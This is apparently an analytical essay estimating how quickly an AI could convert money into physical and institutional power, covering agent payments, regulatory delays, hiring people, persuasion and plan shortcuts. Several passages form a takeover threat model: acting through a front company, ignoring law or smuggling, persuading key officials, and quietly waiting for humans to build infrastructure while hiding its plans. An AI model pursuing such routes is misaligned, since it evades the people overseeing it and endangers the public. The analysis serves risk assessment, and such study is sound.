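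Poddar (2025) reports in *Bybit hack update* that, of the $1.4 billion stolen, $63 million was frozen by late May, three months after the theft, and about $644 million could no longer be traced. The remaining nearly $700 million was still traceable but not frozen. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says a significant part of the stolen funds lay dormant after the theft.

These figures do not measure how much the hackers could spend. The hackers may still hold cryptocurrency that investigators have lost track of, and may already have spent funds that investigators can still trace. In its notice five days after the theft, the FBI said it expected the hackers to convert the assets into ordinary money "eventually". The hackers took the funds quickly, but they probably could not use at least some of them for months.

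Banks stopped or recovered about 93 percent of the money in the Bangladesh orders. Three months after the Bybit theft, less than 5 percent of the stolen funds were frozen. The difference is probably mainly because a bank can refuse to carry out an order, whereas a blockchain transfer needs no bank's approval, so defenders have to catch the funds afterward. They also need help from many companies, and Bybit complained that one exchange refused to cooperate, according to The Hacker News (2025). Financial controls can slow a thief a great deal, but how much depends on where the money is.

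### Payments by AI agents

A customer can let an AI spend their money, so the AI doesn't need to steal any or open an account. In 2025 and 2026, technology and payment companies built protocols for this. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which had more than 60 partner organizations by early 2026. The customer first signs an "intent mandate" stating what they want and setting limits. A "cart mandate" then records what the agent has chosen, and a "payment mandate" records what the customer will pay. Stripe and OpenAI have a rival protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. Visa launched a service in April 2026 that connects agents to its card network, though Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes it as a pilot with a handful of partners.

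A spending limit lets small purchases go through at machine speed and makes larger ones wait for a person. Suppose an agent may spend up to $1,000 without asking, and its owner takes four hours to approve anything larger. Ten larger purchases take 40 hours of waiting if each depends on the one before, but four hours if the agent can submit them together. Raising the limit would remove the wait but risk more expensive mistakes.

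The law on those mistakes is unsettled. According to Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, no law in force in the US, EU or UK in November 2026 was written for purchases by AI agents, so existing rules apply. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that under US law on electronic transfers, a consumer who gives an agent their credentials has presumably authorized its payments, even if the agent goes beyond what they wanted. Credit card law gives consumers more grounds to dispute a purchase, such as not having accepted the goods.

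Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider. The rules have no procedure for disputes over agents, and Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* adds that no rule makes the company running the agent platform liable. In the EU, a proposal of 11 November would let consumers decide how freely agents can buy. As long as customers and merchants bear most of the losses, they have good reason to keep spending limits low.

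### From money to something useful

The times in the next table are for a buyer who already has money in a working account. The times for cloud computing and contract labor are rough estimates. Those for machinery come from the shipping and transformer figures given earlier.

| Purchase | Time to pay | Time until the buyer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing within an existing customer's limits | Seconds | Minutes |
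| A large cloud order from a new customer | Seconds to a day | Days to months, depending on checks and spare capacity |
| Contract labor through an online platform | Seconds to a day | Hours or days before work starts |
| A machine in stock in China, shipped to Chicago | An hour to a few days | About 7 weeks |
| A large power transformer | An hour to a few days | About 128 weeks |

Cloud computing is the purchase that arrives soonest after payment, because the machines are already running and the provider only has to assign them. A contractor has to read the request and agree to it before starting, but may start before the money reaches their bank if the platform guarantees payment.

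Opening an account can delay a purchase more than the payment does. If a bank takes two weeks to approve a new company account, a buyer who wants an hour of cloud computing spends almost the whole time waiting for the bank. For a buyer who wants a transformer, the same two weeks are about 1.5 percent of the total wait. They could delay delivery by more than two weeks, however, if the manufacturer requires a deposit and another customer takes the production slot first.

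## Laws, licences, courts and public offices

A manufacturer that takes a deposit for a transformer needs a customer it can sue. A buyer that wants to hold resources openly also depends on public institutions for title to its land and equipment, licences to operate and export, clearance for some mergers and foreign investments, and courts that will enforce its claims.

### Acting through people and companies

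An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own a factory, sign a contract in its own name or bring a lawsuit. Some US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) described Tennessee's bill as still pending in June. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also bar AI from owning property or holding corporate office.

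These laws would do little to stop an AI from working through a company. The bill before the Ohio Legislature excludes AI systems from its definition of a person but keeps every entity that state law already recognizes. Under the bill, a human director could probably still legally follow an AI's advice on every decision. Delaware, where many US companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human, and a UK company needs at least one human director. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control a US limited liability company with no human members, but other scholars dispute this. It would be simpler for an AI to find one willing person, who can usually register a company within a day.

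### How long official procedures take

The table's times for foreign investment come from the *Annual Report to Congress* of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. The export figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* and the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. The other times are legal limits, official targets or rough averages.

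| Procedure | Usual time | Main kinds of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a UK company online | Within 24 hours | Queue |
| US merger review | 30 days, often about a year for an in-depth investigation | Rule-set wait, human response |
| EU merger review | 25 working days, plus at least 90 for an in-depth review | Rule-set wait |
| US foreign-investment review | Up to 45 days, plus 45 for an investigation | Rule-set wait |
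| US export licence | 62 days on average in 2025 | Queue, human response |
| UK export licence | 66% within 20 working days | Queue, human response |
| US approval of a new drug, after the trials | 10 months, or 6 with priority, plus a 60-day initial check | Queue, human response |
| US patent | More than two years | Queue |
| US federal civil case that goes to trial | About three years | All three |

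A legal deadline often becomes the normal duration. CFIUS must finish its first review within 45 days, and the median for cases that closed at that stage in 2025 was 45 days. Cases that went on to an investigation, which has its own 45-day limit, took a median of 91 days in total. The extra day arises because a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day.

A US patent application takes two years or more, mostly because it waits in a queue. An examiner spends roughly 20 hours on it. An inventor who drafts the application 100 times faster still has to wait for the examiner, but the patent office could clear the whole queue if it used AI to do the examiners' work. The same is true of many public offices, where applicants wait for officials to finish thinking about other people's cases.

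### What better paperwork can save

An AI can draft an application, search the records and check that nothing is missing. Suppose a foreign buyer's lawyers need four weeks to prepare a CFIUS notice. On the 2025 averages, CFIUS then takes about a week to comment on the draft and five days to accept the final version, and a case that goes to investigation takes another 83 days. The total is 123 days. If an AI prepares the notice at 100 times human speed, the total falls to about 95 days, a speedup of about 1.3 times.

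The real wait can be much longer than the official averages, which leave out days when the legal clock was stopped, so Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) advises companies to plan for the full elapsed time. Lapses in government funding stopped the clock for more than 120 days during 2025 and early 2026. The first lapse lasted 43 days, longer than the time the AI saved. Companies also withdrew and refiled 51 of the 207 notices they submitted in 2025, and each refiling started a new review.

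A complete application may not be enough to get an export licence quickly. The rules give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nine days for a first look and other agencies 30 days to advise, and allow 90 days for the whole process. The average processing time was 38 days in 2023 and 62 in 2025. These averages cover only applications BIS has finished processing, so they leave out any that it holds indefinitely.

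Companies report much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 technology exporters in early 2026, 56 percent said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. Most of these companies were in the semiconductor industry, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Several said BIS was holding applications for China at the last stage until its leaders decided on a policy. A faster applicant can answer questions sooner, but that does not shorten the wait for a policy decision.

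Senators and BIS explain the slowdown differently. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators linked it to the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20 percent of its staff. BIS says it has ended the previous administration's "rubber-stamping" of applications. More staff or AI assistance would help with delays caused by understaffing, but not with those caused by a deliberate choice to review applications more closely.

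Notice periods and votes are even less flexible. A Delaware corporation must give shareholders at least 20 days' notice of a vote on a merger. An AI could write the merger agreement in minutes, but the company would still have to wait at least 20 days after giving notice to hold the vote.

### When machines write the filings

If many people use AI to write applications, the queue can grow for everyone. The best data come from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about 20 years, roughly 11 percent of these cases involved people without lawyers. In fiscal year 2025, the share was 16.8 percent, or 41,490 cases, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before the rise.

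The growth was mostly in cases where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs. Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to the tools at about the same time.

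Courts now have more to read. Self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 produced an average of 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The number of cases also grew, so such entries per court rose by 158 percent. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge says that a litigant who once filed one or two motions can now file "10 motions in 20 minutes".

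So far, this has not visibly lengthened federal cases. Shah and Levy found that about the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as in 2015–2019. One reason may be that weak complaints are quick to dismiss. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints with signs of AI drafting, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. But the 180-day measure would miss delays later in a case, and only Congress can add permanent federal judges.

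The evidence of delay is stronger in Britain, where a dismissed worker can ask an employment tribunal for interim relief, an emergency order that keeps the job or the pay in place until the full hearing. Walker and Clarke (2026), the presidents of the tribunals, report in *Applications for interim relief* that tribunals across Great Britain used to receive perhaps 20 such requests a year. Most offices now each receive about 20 a month, often with signs of AI use, and tribunals postpone other hearings to make room.

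The standard hearing lasts up to three hours: one for the judge to read, one for both sides to speak and one for the judge to decide. Twenty hearings a month could take up to 60 hours of a judge's time at a single office. An AI that read and decided instantly would save up to two hours per hearing, but the tribunal must still give the parties at least seven days' notice.

The wider employment tribunal backlog is harder to attribute to AI. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* reports that open single cases rose from 45,000 to 64,000 in the year to March 2026, and that lawyers think a new employment law contributed.

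A planner could also use the courts to get ahead in another queue. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that self-represented filings in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100. Nearly all of the increase came from people asking the court to make the US immigration agency process their stalled applications. Online guides recommended drafting the filings with an AI chatbot and submitting them in Vermont, where the court had a reputation for being fast. This may work for the first few applicants, but as more people file, the court can develop a backlog too.

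### When institutions move fast

Institutions can work much faster when somebody with authority decides they should. Moderna applied for emergency use of its Covid-19 vaccine on 30 November 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it 18 days later. An ordinary review would have taken at least eight months, even with priority. The FDA could use the emergency route because the US health secretary had declared in March that it was justified. The agency accepted about two months of safety data for most volunteers, instead of the longer record it would want for full approval, which it granted in January 2022.

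The FDA has since tried to offer fast review outside emergencies. In June 2025, it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, with a target of one to two months per review. The agency chooses which companies receive them. A voucher can save a company most of a year, but the agency could not give every application the same attention without more or faster reviewers.

Military purchasing can also speed up. In May 2007, US Defense Secretary Robert Gates made mine-resistant vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority after roadside bombs killed many soldiers in Iraq. The military ordered from several companies at once, chose proven technology and accepted vehicles that met only basic requirements. Thousands were in use by the middle of 2008, whereas a major new weapon often takes a decade or more to reach troops. Congress also had to provide the money, and factories still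 had to build the vehicles.

A crisis can lead to decisions like these, so a plan that unfolds during one might face shorter waits than the averages suggest. Emergency powers can also help the people trying to stop a plan. The governor of Texas halted data center connections with a single order. Legislators can also move quickly when they think their own power is at stake. South Korea's often take months to pass a law, but after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, 190 of them reached the chamber and voted to end it in less than three hours. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

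### If the actor ignores the law

Someone trying to seize power may act without permission, which would eliminate some delays. Nobody needs a patent to use an invention. Two companies that secretly follow the same AI can coordinate without waiting for merger clearance. A laboratory can make an unapproved drug, although hospitals and pharmacies will usually refuse to handle it.

Other delays remain because the law also binds the other party to a deal. A chip supplier that ships without a required export licence risks a large fine, so it will normally wait for the licence even if the buyer doesn't want to. In February 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a $252 million penalty against the equipment maker Applied Materials for illegal exports.

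Smuggling can get around the supplier's caution. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, large-scale evasion is possible. But the alleged scheme relied on insiders at the manufacturer and on intermediary companies, and finding such partners takes time too. It also exposed the participants to arrest and the goods to seizure.

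Property and court judgments depend even more on other people. Someone who occupies a factory by force without holding the title may not be able to sell the factory, insure it or borrow against it. A forged judgment is useful only if banks and bailiffs act on it. An actor who discredits the courts also loses their help in collecting debts and enforcing contracts.

A new government faces the same problem on a larger scale. On 13 March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, took the government buildings within hours and installed Wolfgang Kapp as German chancellor. But workers went on a general strike, most senior civil servants refused his orders, and the central bank would not release money to him. His soldiers could not make them cooperate, and Kapp gave up after four days.

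Legitimacy is sometimes quicker to obtain. Many coups succeed quickly because officials keep working for whoever holds the capital city, and a takeover that leaves the existing government in place may not need public acceptance. Automation could also weaken this obstacle. Kapp needed railway workers, clerks and bankers, but an AI that already ran the trains, records and payments would need to win over fewer people.

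## Acting through people

Until an AI has capable robots, it needs people to act for it. A technician has to install the server, a company director has to sign the lease, and a manager has to decide whether to follow the AI's advice. Workers may produce more in a day under an AI's direction, but someone still has to ask them first and wait for an answer.

### How long people take to respond

Adults read English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so a 5,000-word contract takes about 20 minutes to read, even if an AI wrote it in seconds.

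Replies take longest when the other person is busy with something else. In the live text chats studied in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), expert debaters took an average of 95 seconds to send a 54-word reply, while the AI systems sent 294 words in under a second. Email is slower, with researchers at Yahoo Labs and the University of Southern California finding in 2015 that half of all replies arrived within 47 minutes, not counting the many messages nobody answered.

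Approval can take days if the person has to check something. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In early 2026, one in ten code changes that a colleague commented on in review took more than about 73 hours to go from first draft to acceptance.

| Response | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Reading 5,000 words | 20 minutes |
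| Replying in a live chat | 1–2 minutes |
| Replying to an email | 47 minutes (median, if a reply comes at all) |
| Writing a code change and getting it through a careful review | Up to 3 days for nine changes in ten |
| Ambulance arriving after a US emergency call | About 7 minutes |
| New employee starting work | Often 2 weeks or more, because of notice at the old job |

An ambulance arrives quickly because its crew is paid to be ready. An AI with money could likewise keep electricians or drivers on standby, but it would have to know in advance which skills it needed and where.

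### Waiting for one person, any person or everyone

Suppose an AI sends a request to ten people at once, and each replies independently after an average of eight hours. The simplest model of these waits is the exponential distribution, in which someone who has not yet replied has the same chance of replying in the next hour no matter how long they have had the message. The chance that a given person has not replied after t hours is e^(−t/8).

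If a reply from any one of the ten is enough, the AI waits only for the first. The chance that nobody has replied after t hours is e^(−t/8) raised to the tenth power, or e^(−10t/8), so the average wait is 8/10 = 0.8 hours. If the AI needs one particular person, the average wait is eight hours.

If all ten must agree, the first reply still takes 0.8 hours on average. Nine people are then left, so the next reply takes another 8/9 of an hour, the one after that 8/8, and so on until the last person takes eight hours. The total is

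8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 23.4 hours

The table gives the average wait in hours for groups of different sizes.

| Who has to reply | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of them | 8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| All of them, asked together | 8 | 23.4 | 41.5 |
| All of them, asked one after another | 8 | 80 | 800 |

Asking more people gets an AI a faster answer when any one of them will do, but a slower one when all of them must agree. An AI that needs a driver can ask a hundred drivers, but an AI that needs a particular piece of land has to get its owner's consent. A majority vote falls in between, since waiting for six of ten people to reply takes 6.8 hours on average, slightly less than waiting for one named person.

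The gain from faster thinking also depends on which people are needed. Suppose a person needs an hour to prepare the request and an AI with s = 100 needs 36 seconds. If any one of ten people will do, the whole step falls from 1.8 hours to 0.81, a speedup of 2.2. The speedup is 1.12 if one named person is needed and 1.04 if all ten are.

In practice, people's reply times are correlated. Ten people in the same office all go home at about the same time, so asking all of them at 7 p.m. may be no better than asking one. Asking people in several time zones helps. A shared emergency can also make everyone respond faster. Under the model, 190 of South Korea's 300 legislators would take eight hours to respond. On the night martial law was declared, that many reached the chamber and voted in less than three hours.

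### Software companies as a test

Software companies provide the best evidence of what happens when AI speeds up one step and people still do the next. Developers usually submit each change as a pull request, which lets colleagues check the change before it becomes part of the main version of the program.

In June 2025, the technology chief of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as before. AI may account for only part of that increase. He and colleagues attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI after comparing developers with their own earlier records and allowing for company-wide trends.

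The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each one handled twice as many. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that got a commented human review took more than about 63 hours. That threshold later peaked near 114 hours. Pull requests labeled as written by AI also took about 20 percent longer than others of similar size to get from the first human review to a decision.

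*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a similar pattern across 1,255 teams. Those that used AI heavily completed 98 percent more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91 percent. The figures come from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking developers' work.

Human review constrained output but did not stop it from doubling. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found much stronger limits later in the process. The study compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases.

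If releases come out 30 percent more often, the average gap between them shrinks by 23 percent. Developers may not want to release more often, so reviewers and managers may not be responsible for the whole difference. Total use of new apps did not rise in any of four large app marketplaces, either because the extra apps were poor or because users take time to find them.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. The elasticity measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a one-step version of the formula that gives code and human effort equal weight, doubling the code raises final output by 21 percent. The gains approach a ceiling, as in Amdahl's law, so ten times as much code raises output by 26 percent, and so does an unlimited amount.

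### The novelty bottleneck

Better AI might seem to make the human share of the work vanish. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that for most work it only shrinks in proportion. His model divides a task into E decisions. For a fraction ν of them, the AI can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. People also spend some effort per decision on checking the output (c_v), correcting it (c_c) and dividing up the work (c_d). Total human effort is then

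H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

In two of the cases that Liang simulates, 30 percent of decisions are novel. A basic AI needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. A more capable AI that catches most of its own mistakes needs 0.36. With either system, doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort. The effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms fall to zero.

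Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from his assumptions. It may also matter less than it sounds, because the proportion can become very small. Suppose a person has to check often enough that the AI has at least an 80 percent chance of making no errors between checks. If the AI gets 99 percent of steps right, the person has to check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a 1,000-step task. At 99.9 percent, the person has to check every 223 steps, or four times. If each check stops the AI for eight hours, the total wait falls from 15 days to 32 hours.

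The model has two important exceptions. The first is a task with a complete specification and an automatic test, such as the Bun port, which needs little human effort whatever its size. The second is an AI that pursues its own goals, which Liang leaves out of the model. Such an AI would not need people to tell it what they want or confirm that they got it, but it would still need them to carry things, sign contracts and grant access. Anyone supervising it would also still want to check its work. Liang's bottleneck is therefore strong evidence about companies that use AI but weak evidence about an AI acting against its users.

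### AIs that hire people

A few experiments have let an AI recruit and direct people. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI shopkeeper called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and lost money. The Decoder reports that newer models made the business profitable in the second phase. Claudius was still a poor employer. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage.

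The startup Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on 10 April 2026. An AI agent called Luna chose the stock and hired two people to staff the shop. Job listings were online within five minutes of Luna's start, according to Claw Times, which relays the company's account. Luna hired renovation contractors by email and held job interviews that lasted five to 15 minutes, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Luna offered the job to half of the candidates it interviewed.

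Advertising and interviewing therefore took very little time. Applicants still had to see the listing, respond and turn up, and some hesitated. One of the two people Luna hired said he had been wary because of AI scams, Moneywise reports.

Luna depended on people for more than shop work. Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease, and its staff still approve significant purchases. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the two workers. An AI without a cooperative company would have to find someone else to fill these roles.

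Online marketplaces offer a larger pool of strangers. RentAHuman, which opened in 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 active listings there on 20 February, while the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, or almost 1,800 per listing. If even a small fraction of those workers are active, simple tasks resemble the case in which any one of many people will do.

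However, few of the customers appear to be AIs. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 tasks listed on 31 May, all but one on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as coming from humans and 72 as coming from agents or bots, which used 20 account names. Users or platforms supply the labels, so they don't prove who was behind a task. One rival marketplace had a single listing and another had none.

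Almost half of the tasks required physical action. Customers then have to check whether the worker did the job, and they asked for photographs as proof in 37 percent of listings. They had already canceled 404 of the 779 tasks. The data cover requests rather than completed work, so they do not show how long an AI has to wait for someone to do the job.

### Talking people round

A reluctant official or manager might not delay an AI much if it could persuade almost anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues give this idea some support. In 18,978 text conversations, they compared AI systems with several groups of people, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI systems shifted opinions on British policy 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, and increased charitable donations by more than three times as much as the fundraisers did.

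The AI systems' speed mattered. When the experimenters limited an AI to messages of human length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Writing faster let the AI include more factual claims, true or false, but the other person still had to read them. At 240 words a minute, reading the AI's side of a typical conversation takes about eight minutes.

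Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. If these rates also applied to requests for help and each person decided independently, an AI would have a 99.9 percent chance of persuading at least one of ten opponents, and a human who succeeds 30 percent of the time would have a 97 percent chance. The AI would have about a one in 1,500 chance of persuading all ten, and the human's chance would be far lower. Better persuasion would therefore make the most practical difference when a plan depends on one specific person.

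These rates are probably too high for requests that require a real sacrifice, since changing your mind about a policy in a paid survey is easier than signing away a building. The experiments also leave out the wait for a busy person to answer, because the participants had already agreed to a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. This matters little if an AI needs a single signature, but an AI that needs lasting support would have to keep persuading people.

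### Handing approval to AI

An AI doesn't have to persuade people who have already given up their role in a decision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also looked less closely at the changes they reviewed. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Late in the study period, the company began to let AI approve some changes on its own.

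This reduced the share of the company's changes that had to queue for a careful human review, although the wait for one remained longer than before the surge. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. That measure would not detect slower problems, such as code that nobody understands.

Other developers are also reducing human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the share of changes with a human review fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to less than 30 percent. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to agents that code "must not be reviewed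 by humans". Other developers insist that people should keep the final decision.

Partial delegation saves less time than these shares might suggest. Suppose a plan needs ten approvals in a row and each human approval takes an average of eight hours. If people still review 68 percent of the steps, the expected wait falls from 80 hours to 54. If they review only one, it falls to eight hours, but faster AI thinking cannot shorten that remaining wait.

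People are also likely to keep the most important approvals for themselves. Code changes are good candidates for automatic approval because a company can usually reverse a bad one within minutes. Leases and large payments are harder to undo, and even Andon Labs, whose business is testing AI autonomy, kept control of both. A person with the final say can also refuse, as a human maintainer did with malicious code in a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

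Companies have their own motive to remove human delays, which is the strongest reason to expect fewer of them. At the company in the study, AI reviews outnumbered human ones within months of the order to double output. An AI that started a plan after its users had handed over most approvals would face far fewer waits than one that had to get each permission itself.

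## Choosing plans that avoid the slow steps

An AI that waits for people's approvals can still finish sooner by choosing a better plan. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this, because its ceiling on speedup, 1/(1 − p), applies to a fixed list of steps, where p is the fraction of the original time spent on steps that can be sped up. A planner can choose among many lists, each with its own p, and needs only one with short waits. This is the main objection to treating Amdahl's law as a limit on fast AI, and it is a good one. The planner is limited instead by the critical path of the quickest plan it can find.

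### A faster plan for the factory

The small factory in the earlier example took 18 months at human speed and 13.05 months with an AI that thought 100 times faster. Suppose the company leases an empty building instead of putting up a new one. Construction falls from eight months to three and the wait for permits from three months to one, so the building is ready after 4.04 months. But the new equipment still takes nine months to arrive and commissioning takes two more, so the factory opens at month 11.04. If the company also finds used equipment that arrives in two months, the factory opens at month 6.05, about a third of the time the original plan took at human speed.

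| Plan | Months at human speed | Months at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New building, new equipment | 18 | 13.05 |
| Leased building, new equipment | 17 | 11.04 |
| Leased building, used equipment | 17 | 6.05 |

Together, the two changes save a human team only one month, because its programmers are still writing the control software until month 14. The same changes save the AI seven months. A human team might reasonably decide that used equipment isn't worth the trouble, but a fast-thinking AI has a stronger reason to look for it. Records of how people run projects may therefore understate how many shortcuts exist.

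Almost none of the remaining 6.05 months is thinking time. The company waits one month for permits, three for construction and two for the trials. A planner that wants to open sooner has to change the plan again, perhaps by buying a factory that already makes something similar.

### Ways around a slow step

Leasing an existing building saves the time it would take to construct one. Using existing equipment saves the most time when it already makes what the plan needs. *Contra EY*, a June 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commenter who explains that an automated factory makes a particular set of products, and that somebody has to adjust the machines by hand before they can make anything else. People also load the raw materials, carry unfinished goods between lines and test the results. An AI that bought the factory or outbid its customers would still have to wait for the retooling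 if it needed a different product.

**Starting the slow steps early.** In the leased building, ordering new equipment five months before the rest of the project begins would bring the opening forward as much as buying used equipment. But the company would have to know what to order that early. The commenter in *Contra EY* points out that engineers usually design a product before the machines that make it. A fast thinker can finish the product design almost at once, which makes early orders safer, unless the design depends on tests that nobody has run yet.

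**Waiting for people to build it.** Companies are already building power plants, chip factories and robots for their own reasons. Suppose a plan needs infrastructure that takes five years to build, followed by six months of other work. An AI that starts from nothing needs five and a half years, while one that waits for people to build the infrastructure needs only six months once it is finished. The AI's own plan is 11 times shorter, although the infrastructure takes just as long to build. AI taking over in months may therefore be compatible with the necessary industry taking many years to build, because the months are counted from when that industry already exists.

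Waiting for people to build the infrastructure takes little effort and looks innocent, which makes it attractive to an AI that is hiding its plans. But people choose what to build, and they may stop or add safeguards. AI companies also replace their models often, so an AI that waits may be switched off before the infrastructure is ready, and its successor may have different goals.

The AI may also have to wait to develop the skills it needs. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems become good at what they can practice, and that outside programming, most of the material they would practice on doesn't exist yet. They would get it only as businesses put them to work. If Reed is right, an AI would become able to run a complicated plan in the physical world at about the time people had given it access to much of that world.

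**Running alternatives side by side.** The company could order both used and new equipment on the same day, though it would have to pay for two sets of machines. If the used machines work, the factory opens at month 6.05. If they fail their trials, it opens at month 11.04, because the new machines were already on order. If the company had waited for the failure before ordering new machines, the factory would have opened at month 17.06.

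Parallel work yields less when the attempts resemble each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this with an exponent λ of at most 1. Doubling research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as much effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because many researchers would be repeating each other's work.

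**Replacing experiments with computation** works where people know the governing rules or have recorded a great many results, as with protein structures. Reed doubts that it works elsewhere, because an AI can't easily tell whether it is improving at a task if it never sees real outcomes. He cites evidence from SWE-bench, a test of software repair, that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people react to something, so a simulation can't contain the preferences of customers who have never seen the product.

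Reed calls his own claims bombastic, and the second reason is more speculative than the first. The second reason matters most for plans that depend on how people respond. An election, for example, is harder to simulate than a bridge because its outcome depends on people's preferences. Reed's objection also weakens as companies deploy AI more widely, because the systems are then exposed to more real outcomes.

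**New technology.** Developing a method with faster physical steps takes time, because the development work has to rely on the old methods. Suppose each round of an experiment takes four weeks and a new instrument would cut that to one. An instrument that takes a year to develop saves time only if more than 17 rounds remain, so a planner in a hurry may do better with the slow method.

### How well thinking can replace physical inputs

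The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much a change of method can help. It is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 percent. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper compared with machines and companies then use 0.5 percent more thinking per machine, σ is 0.5. It is zero if the only available method uses the inputs in a fixed ratio, and it is higher when there are more methods to choose from. In the study of GitHub developers, σ was only 0.25.

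Let K be the amount of physical input and L the amount of thinking, both starting at 1. With equal weights on the two, the usual formula for output is

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as thinking grows without limit. Only the physical term remains, and with K held at 1, output approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows the factor by which output rises as thinking increases and physical inputs stay the same.

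| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

The row for 0.5 matches Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, because the two formulas are the same at that elasticity. It also matches an example in the 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, which imagines an economy that produces only articles and buildings. Writing articles 100 times faster might only double the size of that economy, because people would still need buildings to live in.

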